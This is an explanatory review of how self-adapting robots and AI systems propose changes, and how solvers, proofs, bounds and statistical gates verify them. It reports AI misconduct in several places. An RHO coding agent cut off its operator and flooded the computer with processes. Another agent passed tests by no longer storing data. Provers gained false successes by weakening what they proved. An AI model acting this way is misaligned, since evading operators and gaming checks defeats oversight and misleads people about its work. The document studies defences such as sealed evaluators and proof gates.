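Ye and colleagues tested NeSy-Edge on Loghub, a public collection of system logs, adding different amounts of noise to the messages. At the highest noise level, it reached up to 75 per cent accuracy in finding root causes and up to 65 per cent from start to finish, using about 1,500 megabytes of local memory. They compared each stage with other methods but found few comparable complete systems, so it isn't clear how a single neural model with the same logs and past cases would perform. Because the logs are recordings, the test can't show whether a recommended repair would have fixed the fault. An error rate of at least 35 per cent seems acceptable for advice to an engineer, but not for automatic repairs.

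### Adding a rule after a failure

A system can sometimes improve without knowing the deeper cause of a failure, simply by forbidding the action that led to it. In *LogicGuard* (Gokhale, Srivastava and Bullo, 2025), one language model chooses actions in a simulated world and another reviews the record afterwards and writes rules in temporal logic. The rules have the form

G (situation → X action allowed or forbidden)

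where G means "always" and X means "at the next step". In the game Minecraft, for example, an agent that already has a wooden pickaxe may not make another. A conventional program checks each proposed action against the rules and asks for a different one if it breaks any.

Gokhale and colleagues tested this on 100 simulated household tasks. An existing language-model planner, InnerMonologue, completed 47 of them alone and 72 with LogicGuard. But with LogicGuard, the second model reviewed only the failed tasks, and the planner then retried them up to twice. The paper describes no such retries for InnerMonologue alone. If 53 tasks failed at first, up to two plain retries with a 27 per cent chance of success each would also have raised the total to about 72. The models ran at a low randomness setting, which makes so many lucky retries less likely, but only a test with equal numbers of attempts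 could show how much the rules contributed. InnerMonologue alone also had less information than the planner with rules, because it received feedback during each attempt but had nothing to carry over to the next.

The Minecraft results come from five runs per method. InnerMonologue obtained a diamond in four runs, averaging 45.5 actions. With LogicGuard, it succeeded in all five and averaged 35.8 actions. Another planner, SayCan, never made a wooden tool on its own but obtained a diamond in all five runs with LogicGuard. The rules here also came from earlier rounds of play.

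The checking program enforces each rule exactly, but nobody verifies that the rule is right. LogicGuard deletes any rule that blocks the agent too often, so that bad rules don't leave it stuck. This is reasonable for rules about pickaxes but would be dangerous for a hospital robot, which could remove a rule against entering a slippery corridor by repeatedly trying to enter it. LogicGuard's design also allows experts to add safety rules, which would need protection from deletion, but the experiments used none.

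The available vocabulary also limits what the rules can express. Suppose the agent has to put four plates into four boxes, one in each. There are 24 correct arrangements. LogicGuard's vocabulary treats every plate and box separately, so a rule that allows all 24 becomes very complicated. Gokhale and colleagues identify such gaps in vocabulary as the most common reason for LogicGuard's failures on household tasks.

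### Revising a model of the world

A system can correct its description of an action instead of forbidding the action. Planning programs describe each action by its preconditions, which must hold beforehand, and its effects. For the hospital robot, going through a ward door might have the precondition "the robot is at the door" and the effect "the robot is in the ward". If the hospital installs badge readers, the action fails, and the robot can add the precondition "the robot has a badge". Every later plan that uses a ward door then includes fetching a badge, without retraining.

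But one failure can support several corrections. The door may have jammed, or the hospital may lock it only at night. If the robot wrongly concludes that all doors need badges, it will make many unnecessary trips, though its plans will still look logical. It may need to try different doors at different times to find the right correction.

*Continual Learning and Refinement of Causal Models through Dynamic Predicate Invention* (Crespo-Fernández, Ray and colleagues, 2026) proposes building and repairing such models entirely while the agent is acting. The method can also invent new symbols for patterns that its existing vocabulary doesn't cover. It could, for example, introduce one symbol for all doors with badge readers. This would help with the vocabulary problem. The symbols are meant to be meaningful and reusable, but an engineer still has to work out what an invented symbol stands for before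 checking any rule that uses it.

Neural world models can have causal structure too. *Towards generalizable reinforcement learning via causality-guided self-adaptive representations* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that first determines whether familiar variables now behave differently or new ones have appeared. It then adjusts the affected part of its model, or adds variables and removes unnecessary links. In experiments that included balancing a pole on a cart, the platform game CoinRun and Atari games, the system adapted from a few samples and outperformed existing methods. So causal structure can speed up adaptation even when the system learns its variables from data. Such a model is less useful to an inspector, though, because nobody has given those variables a fixed meaning.

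### Searching for a better program

Language models can now rewrite a robot's whole control program. In *RHO* (Elmaaroufi, Svegliato and colleagues, 2026), a coding agent edits a folder of program files that combine neural networks for vision and grasping with ordinary code. It runs the new version in a simulator, examines errors and images, and revises it. The search accepts a new version R_c if it earns more reward than its parent R_p on a small batch B of training cases:

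Σ_{τ∈B} s_τ(R_c) > Σ_{τ∈B} s_τ(R_p)

Here s_τ is the reward on case τ. The search then tests accepted versions on a larger set of cases and keeps any version that does best on at least some of them, since a program that does poorly overall may still contain the solution to one hard task. At the end, the version with the highest average reward goes into use, although nothing in this process proves that it is safe.

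Elmaaroufi and colleagues compared RHO with CaP-Agent0, which consults language models up to 66 times per trial while the robot is working. RHO's finished program doesn't consult them at all. Both had 100 trials on each of seven simulated tasks:

| Task | RHO successes | CaP-Agent0 successes |
|---|---|---|
| Lift a cube | 98 | 97 |
| Stack cubes | 98 | 98 |
| Restack cubes | 54 | 89 |
| Assemble a nut | 1 | 0 |
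| Wipe up a spill | 100 | 100 |
| Lift with two arms | 53 | 74 |
| Hand over between arms | 86 | 20 |
| Total | 490 of 700 | 478 of 700 |

RHO's lead of 12 successes depends entirely on the handover task. On the other six tasks, CaP-Agent0 has more successes, 458 to 404. RHO's more convincing advantage is that it needs no new code during the task. When CaP-Agent0 had to work in a single pass without visual feedback, its success rate fell from 68 to 24 per cent.

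Another test, LIBERO-PRO, changes the positions of objects or the task descriptions after training. RHO's program succeeded in 45 per cent of 3,000 trials, and CaP-Agent0 in 18 per cent. Two neural networks that turn images and instructions directly into movements, π0.5 and OpenVLA, reached 13 and 0 per cent. These networks had learned from demonstrations of the original tasks. RHO had no demonstrations, but it had practised in the simulator with rewards and could use ready-made tools for vision and grasping, so the comparison doesn't show that explicit code is better than a network with the same information. RHO's program also stayed the same during the test, so the result measures how well it withstands a shift, not how quickly it can adapt. Adapting it would mean searching again, and the search for the seven-task program cost $2,821 in model fees.

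Elmaaroufi and colleagues also had models write programs in more rigid formats, which are easier to analyse and therefore matter for verification. Behaviour trees, which arrange actions and conditions in a hierarchy, reached 34 per cent on the seven tasks, and finite state machines, which move between a fixed set of modes, reached 18 per cent. The model that wrote the state machines reached 35 per cent when it could choose its own format. But it ran its programs in the simulator only five times during the search for state machines, compared with 61 times in the free search, so less testing may explain some of the gap.

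*RoboAuto* (Liu, Ye et al., 2026) adds deliberate experiments to this kind of search. If a robot turns a stove's knob and the burner stays off, the robot can't tell from the failure how far the knob has to turn. RoboAuto writes a separate program to test competing explanations and adds the results to a store of knowledge about objects. These experiments follow the same idea as the causal loop's interventions, but RoboAuto runs them in the simulator or on the real robot.

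RoboAuto succeeded on 89.1 per cent of the short LIBERO-PRO tasks, compared with about 72 per cent for ASPIRE, the strongest rival program-search method. Both used the same coding model and basic tools, which makes this a fairer comparison than one with a neural network, but RoboAuto started with knowledge drawn from demonstration videos of other tasks. Giving ASPIRE the same knowledge improved its results on several tasks, but it still scored lower than RoboAuto.

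In an experiment on five tasks, a basic loop of writing, running and revising programs succeeded 5.2 per cent of the time. Checking each stage and running experiments raised this to 19.2 per cent, and adding stored knowledge raised it to 38.4 per cent. Measuring the objects in the current scene brought the largest gain, to 91.2 per cent. General knowledge about how to grasp a mug was of limited use until the robot had measured the height of the mug in front of it.

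Liu and colleagues also ran 20 trials on each of three tasks with a real robot arm. RoboAuto completed all stages of sorting balls and stacking dishes, and 95.8 per cent of the stages of erasing a board. ASPIRE scored 30, 3.75 and 0 per cent on the same tasks, and π0.5 scored zero on all three. But π0.5 was a ready-made network, while the other two methods could search for programs for these tasks. A person had to reset the scene after every trial and keep the arm safe. RoboAuto tests after each stage whether the objects have ended up where they should, but it doesn't prove anything about the program.

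Comparisons between programs and networks trained on the same task are rarer. Hu (2026) reports in *Multimodal LLM-Assisted Evolutionary Search for Programmatic Control Policies* that, on two standard control tasks, programs found with a language model performed about as well as networks trained with PPO, a common reinforcement-learning method. At equal performance, the program would still be the better choice if engineers need to read it. Even in this comparison, the starting points differ, because the language model has general knowledge that a network trained from scratch lacks.

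A search that rewards high scores can also reward cheating. In an early RHO run, Elmaaroufi and colleagues told a coding agent to stop writing fixed answers for individual test cases. The agent instead cut off the operator's connection and overloaded the computer with processes that kept multiplying. The researchers concluded that instructions in ordinary language are not enough to contain such an agent. RHO now keeps the scoring code and test data out of the agent's reach and rejects any candidate that alters the evaluator's files.

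## Checking one change before it is adopted

A rule, network or program found by search may do well in practice runs, but adopting it on a robot requires stronger evidence. Some changes can be checked more thoroughly than others. A solver can check a new speed limit for every speed and floor the engineers describe, whereas checks on a retrained network usually cover only slight variations of particular pictures.

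### A new speed limit

Suppose the hospital also has a laundry robot that drives through a basement tunnel at up to 3 metres per second. It can count on 2 metres of clear floor ahead, so it has to be able to stop within that distance:

v²/(2μg) + 0.2v ≤ 2.0

The first term is the braking distance at speed v, as in the floor-polish example, where μ is the floor's friction and g = 9.81 m/s². The robot also rolls 0.2v metres in the 0.2 seconds before its brakes engage. On the dry floor, where the friction is 0.6, it needs 1.36 metres to stop from full speed. When a pipe leaks, the friction falls to 0.3 and the robot needs 2.13 metres. That is too far, so its planner proposes a speed limit of 2.9 metres per second.

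The solver receives the assumptions together with the negation of the requirement. In SMT-LIB, a standard input language for solvers, the query looks like this:

```
(declare-const v Real)
(declare-const mu Real)
(assert (and (>= v 0.0) (<= v 2.9)))
(assert (>= mu 0.3))
(assert (> (+ (/ (* v v) (* 2.0 mu 9.81)) (* 0.2 v)) 2.0))
(check-sat)
(get-model)
```

With this query, the solver looks for a speed between 0 and 2.9 and a friction of at least 0.3 at which the robot needs more than 2 metres to stop. It returns "sat", short for satisfiable, and a counterexample such as v = 2.9 and μ = 0.3, where the robot needs 2.01 metres. The planner lowers its proposal to 2.8 and repeats the query. The solver now returns "unsat", which means that no such combination exists. Even in the worst case, the robot stops within 1.89 metres.

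An engineer with a calculator could have found the same answer by trying the highest speed on the most slippery floor. Solvers become worthwhile when many rules interact and nobody can tell which combination is worst. In Latent Space's *The War Against Slop and an Emerging Weapon to Fight it*, Clark Barrett, who helped create the solver cvc5, says Amazon's production systems call cvc5 billions of times a day.

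If detergent has leaked into the water and the true friction is 0.2, the robot needs 2.56 metres to stop at the approved limit. It hits an obstacle 2 metres away at about 1.5 metres per second. The proof is still correct, because it covers only floors with a friction of at least 0.3. Zheng, Weerakoon and colleagues (2026), in *Making Embodied AI Reliable*, warn that conditions in real use, such as degraded sensors or unforeseen surroundings, can break the assumptions behind a verification in this way.

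Assuming a lower minimum friction is safer, but it makes the robot slower. If the engineers assume a friction of at least 0.2, the highest speed limit that passes is about 2.4 metres per second. For an oily floor with a friction of 0.05, it is about 1.3 metres per second. The solver can calculate the limit for any friction value, but only measurements in the tunnel can show which value is realistic.

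Engineers can at least make the assumption hard to overlook. Matsakis (2026), in *'Trust but verify'; or, 'the correctness ratchet'*, describes an automatic test for software projects in which an AI agent has to record the inputs behind each of its judgements. If an input changes, the test fails and the agent has to reconsider the judgement. The approval of the tunnel limit could likewise list the minimum friction and the measurements behind it, so that a lower reading would trigger a new review.

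### Consistency and entailment for rules

A new rule must also be consistent with the existing ones. Suppose the tunnel already has a rule that moving robots must drive at least 2.85 metres per second, so that they don't hold up the carts behind them. No moving robot can obey both this rule and the new limit of 2.8. A consistency check uses the solver to search for a situation in which the robot is moving and all the rules hold. If there is none, the rules conflict. The search requires the robot to be moving because a parked robot satisfies almost any set of rules.

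An entailment check then tests whether the rules guarantee the requirement, as the query about the tunnel limit did. But the check also passes when the rules contradict each other. If the rules for a moving robot are contradictory, no situation satisfies them, including one in which the robot crashes. A planner could then "prove" that a limit of 2.8 metres per second is safe, or that 28 is. The system therefore has to check first that the rules are consistent. The consistency check should return "sat" and the entailment check "unsat".

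### Bounds on a network's outputs

A retrained network has no readable rules to give to a solver, but engineers can calculate how far its outputs can move when its input varies within a given range. They usually ask whether the network is robust, meaning that it gives the same label to every picture that differs from a given one by at most ε in each pixel. The mathematical model allows infinitely many such pictures, so testing can't prove that a network is robust. Finding the exact worst case is possible in principle but NP-hard, so no known method is fast for every network.

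Bound propagation avoids the exact calculation by working with ranges. Take a toy network with two inputs, the glare a and the texture b of a floor. It calculates two scores and outputs the label with the higher one:

wet = max(0, a − b)  dry = max(0, 2b − a)

For a floor with a = 0.6 and b = 0.2, the scores are 0.4 and 0, so the label is "wet". To check all inputs within 0.1 of these values:

1. Replace each input with a range. The glare lies between 0.5 and 0.7, the texture between 0.1 and 0.3.
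2. Carry the ranges through the sums. The lowest value of a − b combines the lowest glare with the highest texture, which gives 0.2, and the highest value is 0.6. For 2b − a, the range is −0.5 to 0.1.
3. Apply the function max(0, ·), which replaces negative values with zero. The wet score lies between 0.2 and 0.6, the dry score between 0 and 0.1. In a deeper network, repeat steps 2 and 3 for every layer.
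4. Compare the ranges. The lowest wet score is above the highest dry score, so the network outputs "wet" for every input in the range.

If the ranges overlap, the check is inconclusive. The network may make a mistake, or the calculated ranges may be too wide because the method treats values that depend on the same input as if they were independent. For example, if x lies between 0.4 and 0.6, the method puts x − x between −0.2 and 0.2, although it is always zero. This extra width accumulates from layer to layer, but it can only cause false alarms, so a pass is still reliable.

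### Verifying a network and its rules together

The robot acts on what its rules derive from the network's labels, so engineers would like to verify both parts at once. *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) made a start by allowing specifications that contain networks, using Marabou, a solver for neural networks. In *Vehicle* (2024), automatic provers check the network, and the engineer uses an interactive prover to combine the result with a proof about the symbolic program.

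Many neuro-symbolic systems reason with probabilities, which these tools don't cover. Manginas, Manginas and colleagues (2025), in *A Scalable Approach to Probabilistic Neuro-Symbolic Robustness Verification*, extended bound propagation to them. In their driving example, two networks look at the same dashcam picture. One estimates the probabilities of a red light and of a car in front. The other divides its probability between braking and accelerating. The rules are that the car brakes for a red light or a car in front, and that it always does exactly one of the two actions. A program compiles these rules into a formula for the probability that the outputs obey them:

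p = brake + accelerate × (1 − red light) × (1 − car in front)

The formula contains only additions, subtractions and multiplications, so the researchers can attach it to the networks like another layer and carry the ranges through to the end. A picture passes if p stays above 0.5 for every allowed change to its pixels.

Suppose these changes leave the probability of a red light between 0.05 and 0.15, of a car between 0.02 and 0.10, of braking between 0.1 and 0.2, and of accelerating between 0.8 and 0.9. The lower bound for p is 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.85 × 0.90, or 0.71, so the picture passes. This bound is too pessimistic, because it combines a braking probability of 0.1 with an accelerating probability of 0.8, and the two must add up to 1. With that constraint, the minimum is 0.79. Such bounds are quick to calculate but crude, and the upper bound here is 1.04, which is impossible for a probability.

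Calculating the range exactly is much harder. In the worst case, a program has to try every combination of the symbols' lowest and highest values, which is about two million combinations for 21 symbols. For each one, it has to add up the probabilities of all the situations that the rules allow. Manginas and colleagues proved that a yes-or-no version of this problem is NP^PP-complete. In such problems, even checking a proposed solution can require solving a hard counting problem. If the program compiles the rules beforehand, it does the counting only once, but it still has to search through the combinations for every picture.

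They measured the difference on sums of handwritten digits, using a network that recognised 98 per cent of single digits. The first version of their paper compares using bound propagation throughout with a hybrid that uses it for the network and an exact optimiser for the rules. For sums of five digits and pixel changes of up to 0.01, the hybrid verified no examples in 72 hours with up to 1,024 processor threads. Bound propagation finished every experiment on one thread. Where both methods finished, bound propagation was nearly as accurate as the hybrid. With changes of up to 0.001, both verified 90.6 per cent of two-digit sums, while for five digits bound propagation verified 76.7 per cent and the hybrid 78.3 per cent. Marabou, an exact verifier, took an average of 314 seconds per picture to check the digit network alone.

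Manginas and colleagues also applied the method to real dashcam pictures of 240 by 320 pixels. The two networks had six layers each and were right in 97.2 and 96.3 per cent of test cases. Each check took about 0.09 seconds:

| Largest change per pixel | Pictures verified |
|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 96.8% |
| 0.00005 | 92.7% |
| 0.0001 | 82.6% |
| 0.0005 | 6.2% |
| 0.001 | 0% |

If brightness runs from 0 to 1, as is usual, even the largest change in the table is only about a quarter of the smallest difference that an ordinary 8-bit picture can record (about 0.004). A wet floor or a new lamp changes the picture far more. The zero in the last row means that the bounds became too loose to prove anything, not that the networks fail there. The researchers expect that certified training, which trains a network to keep its bounds tight, would allow substantially larger changes.

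Another weakness is that the property compares the two networks' outputs only with each other, not with actual road conditions. If the first network misses a red light and the second accelerates, the rule "brake for a red light" counts as satisfied, and p is close to 1. In their agenda for learning-enabled systems, Zheng and colleagues argue that verified properties of a model provide practical assurance only when engineers connect them to the requirements of the whole system. Here, engineers would need separate evidence that the first network detects red lights.

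### SEVIN and visible changes

Most changes that matter to a driver, such as dusk or motion blur, alter thousands of pixels in a coordinated way. *Scalable and Interpretable Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles* (Parameshwaran and Wang, 2025) therefore describes the possible pictures with a few numbers instead of pixel by pixel. Its method, SEVIN, uses an autoencoder, a pair of networks trained on pictures from a driving simulator. The encoder compresses each picture into, for example, eight numbers, and the decoder D turns such numbers back into a picture. Similar pictures end up close together in this eight-dimensional space.

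SEVIN then collects the points that belong to one range of steering actions, such as gentle right turns, and encloses them in a region with flat sides. It can enlarge the region slightly to include unusual cases. Next, it attaches the decoder to the steering network F, so that

H(z) = F(D(z))

leads directly from the eight numbers z to a steering action. An existing network verifier can now try to prove that H gives an action in the right range for every point in the region. This covers all the pictures that the decoder draws from the region, including many that nobody photographed. To include bad conditions, Parameshwaran and Wang train further autoencoders on pictures with altered brightness or added blur.

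The proof applies to the decoder's pictures, however, not the camera's. SEVIN assumes that replacing a real picture with its reconstruction changes the steering output only slightly, and the researchers aim for about 1 per cent. They can measure this on pictures they have. But if the decoder has not learned to reproduce the reflection of a new floor polish, no point in the region represents that reflection, and the measurement provides no evidence about it.

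The regions could also hide mistakes. One definition in the paper sorts pictures by the steering network's own output. If the network consistently turned right where it should turn left, those pictures would land in the region for right turns and could pass. An engineer who adopts the method should instead use labels taken from the recorded driving, which the paper describes elsewhere and which would avoid this problem.

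### Reusing a proof after retraining

A proof about a network applies to one set of weights, so retraining invalidates it even if the network behaves almost the same. The simplest remedy is to repeat the check, which is practical even for thousands of pictures at 0.09 seconds each. With an exact solver that takes 314 seconds per picture, checking 600 pictures would take one machine more than two days, and carrying over the old proof becomes attractive.

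This is possible if the old proof had some margin. In the toy network, the lowest wet score is 0.2 and the highest dry score 0.1, so the margin is 0.1. Suppose that retraining lowers the weight on the glare in the wet score from 1 to 0.9. The glare is at most 0.7 in the range checked, so the wet score can change by at most 0.07. That is less than the margin, and the label is still "wet" everywhere in the range. In general, the old result holds if

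δ_wet + δ_dry < m

where m is the old margin and each δ is the most that a score can change on the inputs covered. For a deep network, an engineer has to carry bounds on these differences through all the layers, and they can grow on the way.

A new network that fails this test may still pass the full check. If the weight falls to 0.85, the wet score can change by up to 0.105, which is more than the margin. But the full check gives a lowest wet score of 0.85 × 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.125, which is still above 0.1. When the test fails, the system should therefore run the full check before it rejects the update.

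A layered design also reduces how much engineers have to recheck after a change. In the driving example, the lower bound of 0.71 depends only on the rules and the ranges of the networks' four probabilities. If a retrained network stays within those ranges, engineers don't have to repeat the calculation for the rules. This is a small case of the assume-guarantee reasoning that Zheng and colleagues recommend for robots, in which each part's proof relies only on stated properties of the other parts. Engineers can use these properties, which form the contracts between parts, to determine which parts they have to recheck.

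A certified update procedure would install new weights only with a new proof or one carried over in this way. But a robot usually retrains because it has met new conditions, and an old proof covers only the old images. If a network is retrained for polished floors, for example, all its guarantees about matt tiles could carry over without covering polished floors. Chiatti and colleagues caution more generally that guarantees for networks often depend on simplified assumptions or heavy computation.

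### Proofs about programs

For a changed program, engineers can aim for a proof that covers every input. Lean, a programming language and proof checker, is a popular tool for this. A human or an AI model writes the proof, and a small part of Lean called the kernel checks every step. The kernel rejects any proof with a wrong step, so whoever writes the proof doesn't need to be reliable.

Lorica (2026), in *Maybe we’ve been thinking about verification backwards*, describes lean-zip, a compression program written in Lean under the direction of Kim Morrison. Its central requirement is that decompressing a compressed file gives back the original:

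decompress(compress(d)) = d for all data d

AI agents repeatedly rewrote the compression program lean-zip to make it faster, and Lean checked the proof after each change. If a change broke the proof, the agents couldn't keep that change until they had a working proof again. In one benchmark, lean-zip compressed 212 megabytes in 4.57 seconds, compared with 5.77 seconds for a program written in Rust, a language known for speed. Other optimised libraries were still faster, and lean-zip used more memory.

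Lorica contrasts this with a coding agent that made a database six times faster by no longer storing the data. The database passed its tests but was useless. A proof could have prevented this if someone had specified that every saved record must survive a restart. Without that requirement, a proof about something else, such as the format of the database's answers, would have succeeded just as the tests did.

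The equation for lean-zip also has a gap, because a program that returns every file unchanged would satisfy it without compressing anything. Measuring file sizes would reveal this immediately. The agents therefore need both a proof that they haven't broken anything the requirement covers and measurements showing that the new version is better.

### Signal's code

Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues at Google DeepMind proved security properties of libsignal, the reference implementation of the Signal messaging protocol (*AlphaProof Code*, November 2026). One AI agent wrote specifications under human guidance, and a team of other agents found the proofs. The system accepted a proof only if Lean's kernel had checked it against the approved specification. The agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof, which rest on about 26,000 lines that people have to trust. Those lines contain the specifications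 and a formal description of how the processor executes its instructions.

The proofs concern the machine code that the processor runs, so they would expose any error a compiler introduced when translating the source code. They cover the handshake that starts a conversation and the continual renewal of keys afterwards. One of the properties proved is that an attacker who steals today's keys can't read earlier messages.

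EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) reports that the proof covers a small test program linked with libsignal, not the whole library, that it leaves out key generation, and that it depends on assumptions about the underlying cryptography. According to *DeepMind AI formally verifies Signal's encryption code*, the proof also excludes group chats, the phone apps and side-channel attacks, which exploit clues such as timing. To test whether their theorems would detect real faults, the researchers put two historical bugs back into the code and, in both cases, obtained a machine-checked proof that the program violated a theorem. The project took four weeks, which is very fast for a proof of this size but far too slow for a robot that needs new braking code during its shift.

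Other projects start from the source code. *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers* (Klaus, Conejero and Tolmach, 2026) describes using existing tools to translate cryptographic code from Rust into Lean, where AI provers complete the proofs. Lean FRO (2026), the organisation behind Lean, takes part in Signal Shot, a separate public effort to verify the Signal protocol and its Rust code with similar tools. Working from source code avoids the detail of machine code, but it relies on both the translation into Lean and the later compilation being correct.

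### When the prover changes the question

An agent that must produce a proof may find it easier to change what it has to prove. In the tunnel robot example, the agent could raise the assumed minimum friction from 0.3 to 0.4. The calculated stopping distance at 3 metres per second would then be 1.75 metres, and the old limit would pass the check even on a floor where it is dangerous.

*An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries* (2026) describes CryptoProver, an agent that wrote proofs for two cryptographic libraries in use. The experiments produced some false successes, which the researchers attribute to failures of trust and context discipline, not to a lack of proving ability. CryptoProver therefore has automatic gates that reject a change if it weakens the claim, adds to what people must take on trust, or breaks another module. The agent may write only the interior of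 the proofs. The whole library must then pass verification again, against human-written contracts that the agent has not altered. The gates block the kinds of cheating that the researchers know about, so a new kind could still get through.

Even a valid proof covers only what its specification states. *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026) therefore adds weaker checks to the proofs. After an agent writes security software, solvers try to prove that the code meets its specification. The software must then give the right answers to standard test inputs, exchange messages with independent programs such as OpenSSL, and pass tests that measure whether its running time reveals secrets. Exchanging messages with other programs can expose a misreading of the protocol that is present in both the specification and the code.

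The tunnel robot needs a similar test. Before it returns to work with its new limit, it could brake once from 2.8 metres per second on the wet floor with nothing in its way. According to the proof, it should stop within 1.89 metres. If it takes 2.56 metres, the engineers know the assumed friction is wrong.

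## What an approval gate guarantees over many changes

The tunnel robot's new speed limit was a single change, but a robot that adapts all year may make hundreds. Each one has to pass an approval gate, an automatic procedure that accepts or rejects a proposed change before it takes effect. If the gate wrongly accepts 1 per cent of bad proposals, there is a 63 per cent chance that it will accept at least one of the first 100.

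### The Gödel machine

The strictest gate would demand a proof every time. Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, described a program that may rewrite any part of its own code, including the part that searches for proofs, but only after proving that the rewrite is useful. The program starts with axioms about its hardware, its own code, its environment and its utility, which is usually the total reward it can expect over the rest of its life. It then tries out pairs of new programs and proofs until it proves a target theorem of the form

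u(switch now) > u(keep searching)

The right-hand side includes every better rewrite that the machine might find if it waited. A rewrite that passes is therefore better than waiting for another, and Schmidhuber calls it globally optimal, provided that the axioms are consistent. The axioms must also be true of the real machine and its surroundings.

Some of these proofs are easy. If a rewrite doubles the speed of the proof search and takes a moment to install, the machine may be able to prove it worthwhile without calculating either utility exactly. For a retrained camera network, the proof would need axioms about which floors the robot will encounter, how they look under each lamp, and how often a wrong label leads to a collision. The axioms may contain probabilities, so uncertainty alone doesn't rule out a proof. Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025) write in *Statistical Gödel Machines* that the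 practical difficulty is obtaining the required model and proof for a complex learning system. Even the network checks in the previous section, which covered only tiny changes to individual pictures, required a lot of computation or were inconclusive.

Schmidhuber also accepted that the machine has to ignore improvements it can't prove, and that more computing power doesn't remove this limit. Gödel showed that any consistent formal system that includes arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable.

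### Why no gate accepts exactly the improvements

Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Improvement Problem*, prove that this problem affects every automatic gate, whether it uses proofs, tests or another AI model. Let p be the current program, q the proposed replacement and J the true score, which may be impossible to compute. The gate V always halts, and V(p, q) = 1 means that it accepts. Two properties would make it ideal:

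- **Soundness:** if V(p, q) = 1, then J(q) > J(p). The gate accepts only real improvements.
- **Completeness:** if J(q) > J(p), then V(p, q) = 1. The gate accepts every real improvement.

No gate has both properties for all programs. The proof uses a simple score, which is 1 if a program outputs 1 on input 0, and 0 otherwise.

1. Take a current program p that outputs 0, so its score is 0.
2. Write a candidate q that runs the gate on the pair (p, q) and then does the opposite of what the verdict calls for. Kleene's recursion theorem, a classic result about programs, guarantees that q can use its own code in this way.
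3. If the gate accepts q, then q outputs 0. It is no better than p, so the gate isn't sound.
4. If the gate rejects q, then q outputs 1. It is a real improvement, so the gate isn't complete.

Moser and colleagues acknowledge that this is close to a restatement of Rice's 1953 theorem. Rice proved that no program can decide, for every possible program, whether what it computes has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. With p fixed, "better than p" is such a property. The new proof also constructs the candidate that defeats the gate. Moser and colleagues extend the argument to an easier task, showing that even a gate that can read the code generating the proposals cannot, in general, find just one improvement among them.

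Adding randomness to the gate doesn't remove this limit. If a gate flips coins and errs at most a third of the time, a deterministic program could simulate every sequence of flips and take the majority verdict, and that program would again be the impossible gate. Keeping the gate's code secret makes the bad candidate harder to find, but the candidate still exists. A proposer that observes which changes pass can also gradually learn to predict the gate.

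The theorem concerns the worst case, so a gate may still work well for a particular robot. It also doesn't apply to a gate that consults a person, because it covers only procedures a computer can carry out alone.

### Which guarantees are still possible

Gates in use have time limits, which restore weaker forms of both guarantees. Moser and colleagues give each candidate at most T steps to run and consider only a finite list of proposals. The gate tries each candidate and returns the first that beats the current program within the limit. It never returns a candidate that fails this test, and it finds one that passes if the list contains any. The self-referential candidate no longer causes trouble, because running the whole gate inside itself would take more than T steps, so it runs out of time and scores 0.

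These guarantees apply only to the score within the time limit. Suppose the hospital tests its robot on six deliveries and counts those that arrive within ten minutes. The robot starts out slow but reliable. Each update makes one delivery fast and causes another to fail altogether:

| Updates accepted | Fast deliveries | Slow deliveries | Failed deliveries | Measured score | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
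| 0 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| 1 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The measured score rises with every update while the true score falls. Moser and colleagues prove that such a series of updates exists for any even number of tasks, without self-reference or an attacker. They recommend periodically repeating the evaluation with a larger limit. In the hospital, waiting an hour for each delivery would reveal the loss. Nobody yet knows how quickly this drift can grow if the proposer adapts to the schedule of longer tests.

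Designers can also give up completeness. A gate that accepts a change only with a checked proof of improvement is sound, but Moser and colleagues show that it misses infinitely many real improvements. One reason is that some programs score 0 because they run forever, and no procedure can confirm this for every such program. Missing these improvements is acceptable only if the robot can safely carry on without them.

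A third option is to restrict what changes the system can propose. In the tunnel example, the robot can propose only a number, the new speed limit. With a friction of at least 0.3, the stopping-distance formula gives a maximum safe limit of about 2.89 metres per second, so a gate can accept exactly the limits that are safe in the model. The self-referential trick fails because a number can't run the gate and change its behaviour according to the verdict. This protection is lost if the robot can rewrite its whole braking program.

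### Statistical Gödel Machines

Retraining a network usually produces measurements instead of proofs. Wu and colleagues therefore replace Schmidhuber's proof with a statistical test and limit the chance of error over the entire series of changes.

The approval gate separates proposing a change from confirming it. If a robot compares 50 equally good networks on the same 100 pictures, the winner will probably look better than the current network through luck alone. The proposer may search like this without limit, but the gate then freezes the chosen candidate, the current version and the test. It draws fresh data only after this step, and uses that data to compare the two versions. Before there are any results, it also sets aside part of an error budget, which is not restored if the candidate fails.

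With a total budget of δ, attempt k may have an error probability of

α_k = δ / (k(k + 1))

The error allowances for all attempts add up to δ, however many attempts there are. The chance of ever accepting a change that isn't an improvement is therefore at most δ, even if later proposals depend on earlier results. By contrast, testing 20 worthless proposals independently at a level of 5 per cent each can give a 64 per cent chance of accepting at least one.

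Later attempts need stronger evidence. Suppose a change really raises the robot's success rate by 5 percentage points, and the hospital wants a 90 per cent chance of accepting it. Wu and colleagues give a formula for how many paired trials are enough with a simple test, where each trial runs both versions on the same task. For a budget of 5 per cent, it gives:

| Attempt | Error allowed | Budget used so far | Paired trials |
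|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5% | 2.5% | 9,500 |
| 2 | 0.83% | 3.3% | 11,000 |
| 10 | 0.045% | 4.5% | 14,700 |
| 100 | 0.0005% | 4.95% | 20,100 |

The number of required trials grows slowly but starts high. At 20 paired trials a day, the first attempt alone would take more than a year. More efficient tests need fewer trials. A simulator can run trials faster, but the result then applies to the simulator.

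In one experiment, a program that calculates integrals repeatedly changed how finely it divides them. Its score was the share of 36 integrals that it got right to within 0.001. Wu and colleagues simulated 2,000 runs of 40 rounds with each gate:

| Gate | Runs with a wrong acceptance | Final score | Comparisons per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick screening only | 76.5% | 75.8% | 320 |
| 5% error allowed per test | 0% | 77.7% | 2,634 |
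| 5% error allowed per run | 0% | 77.7% | 2,848 |

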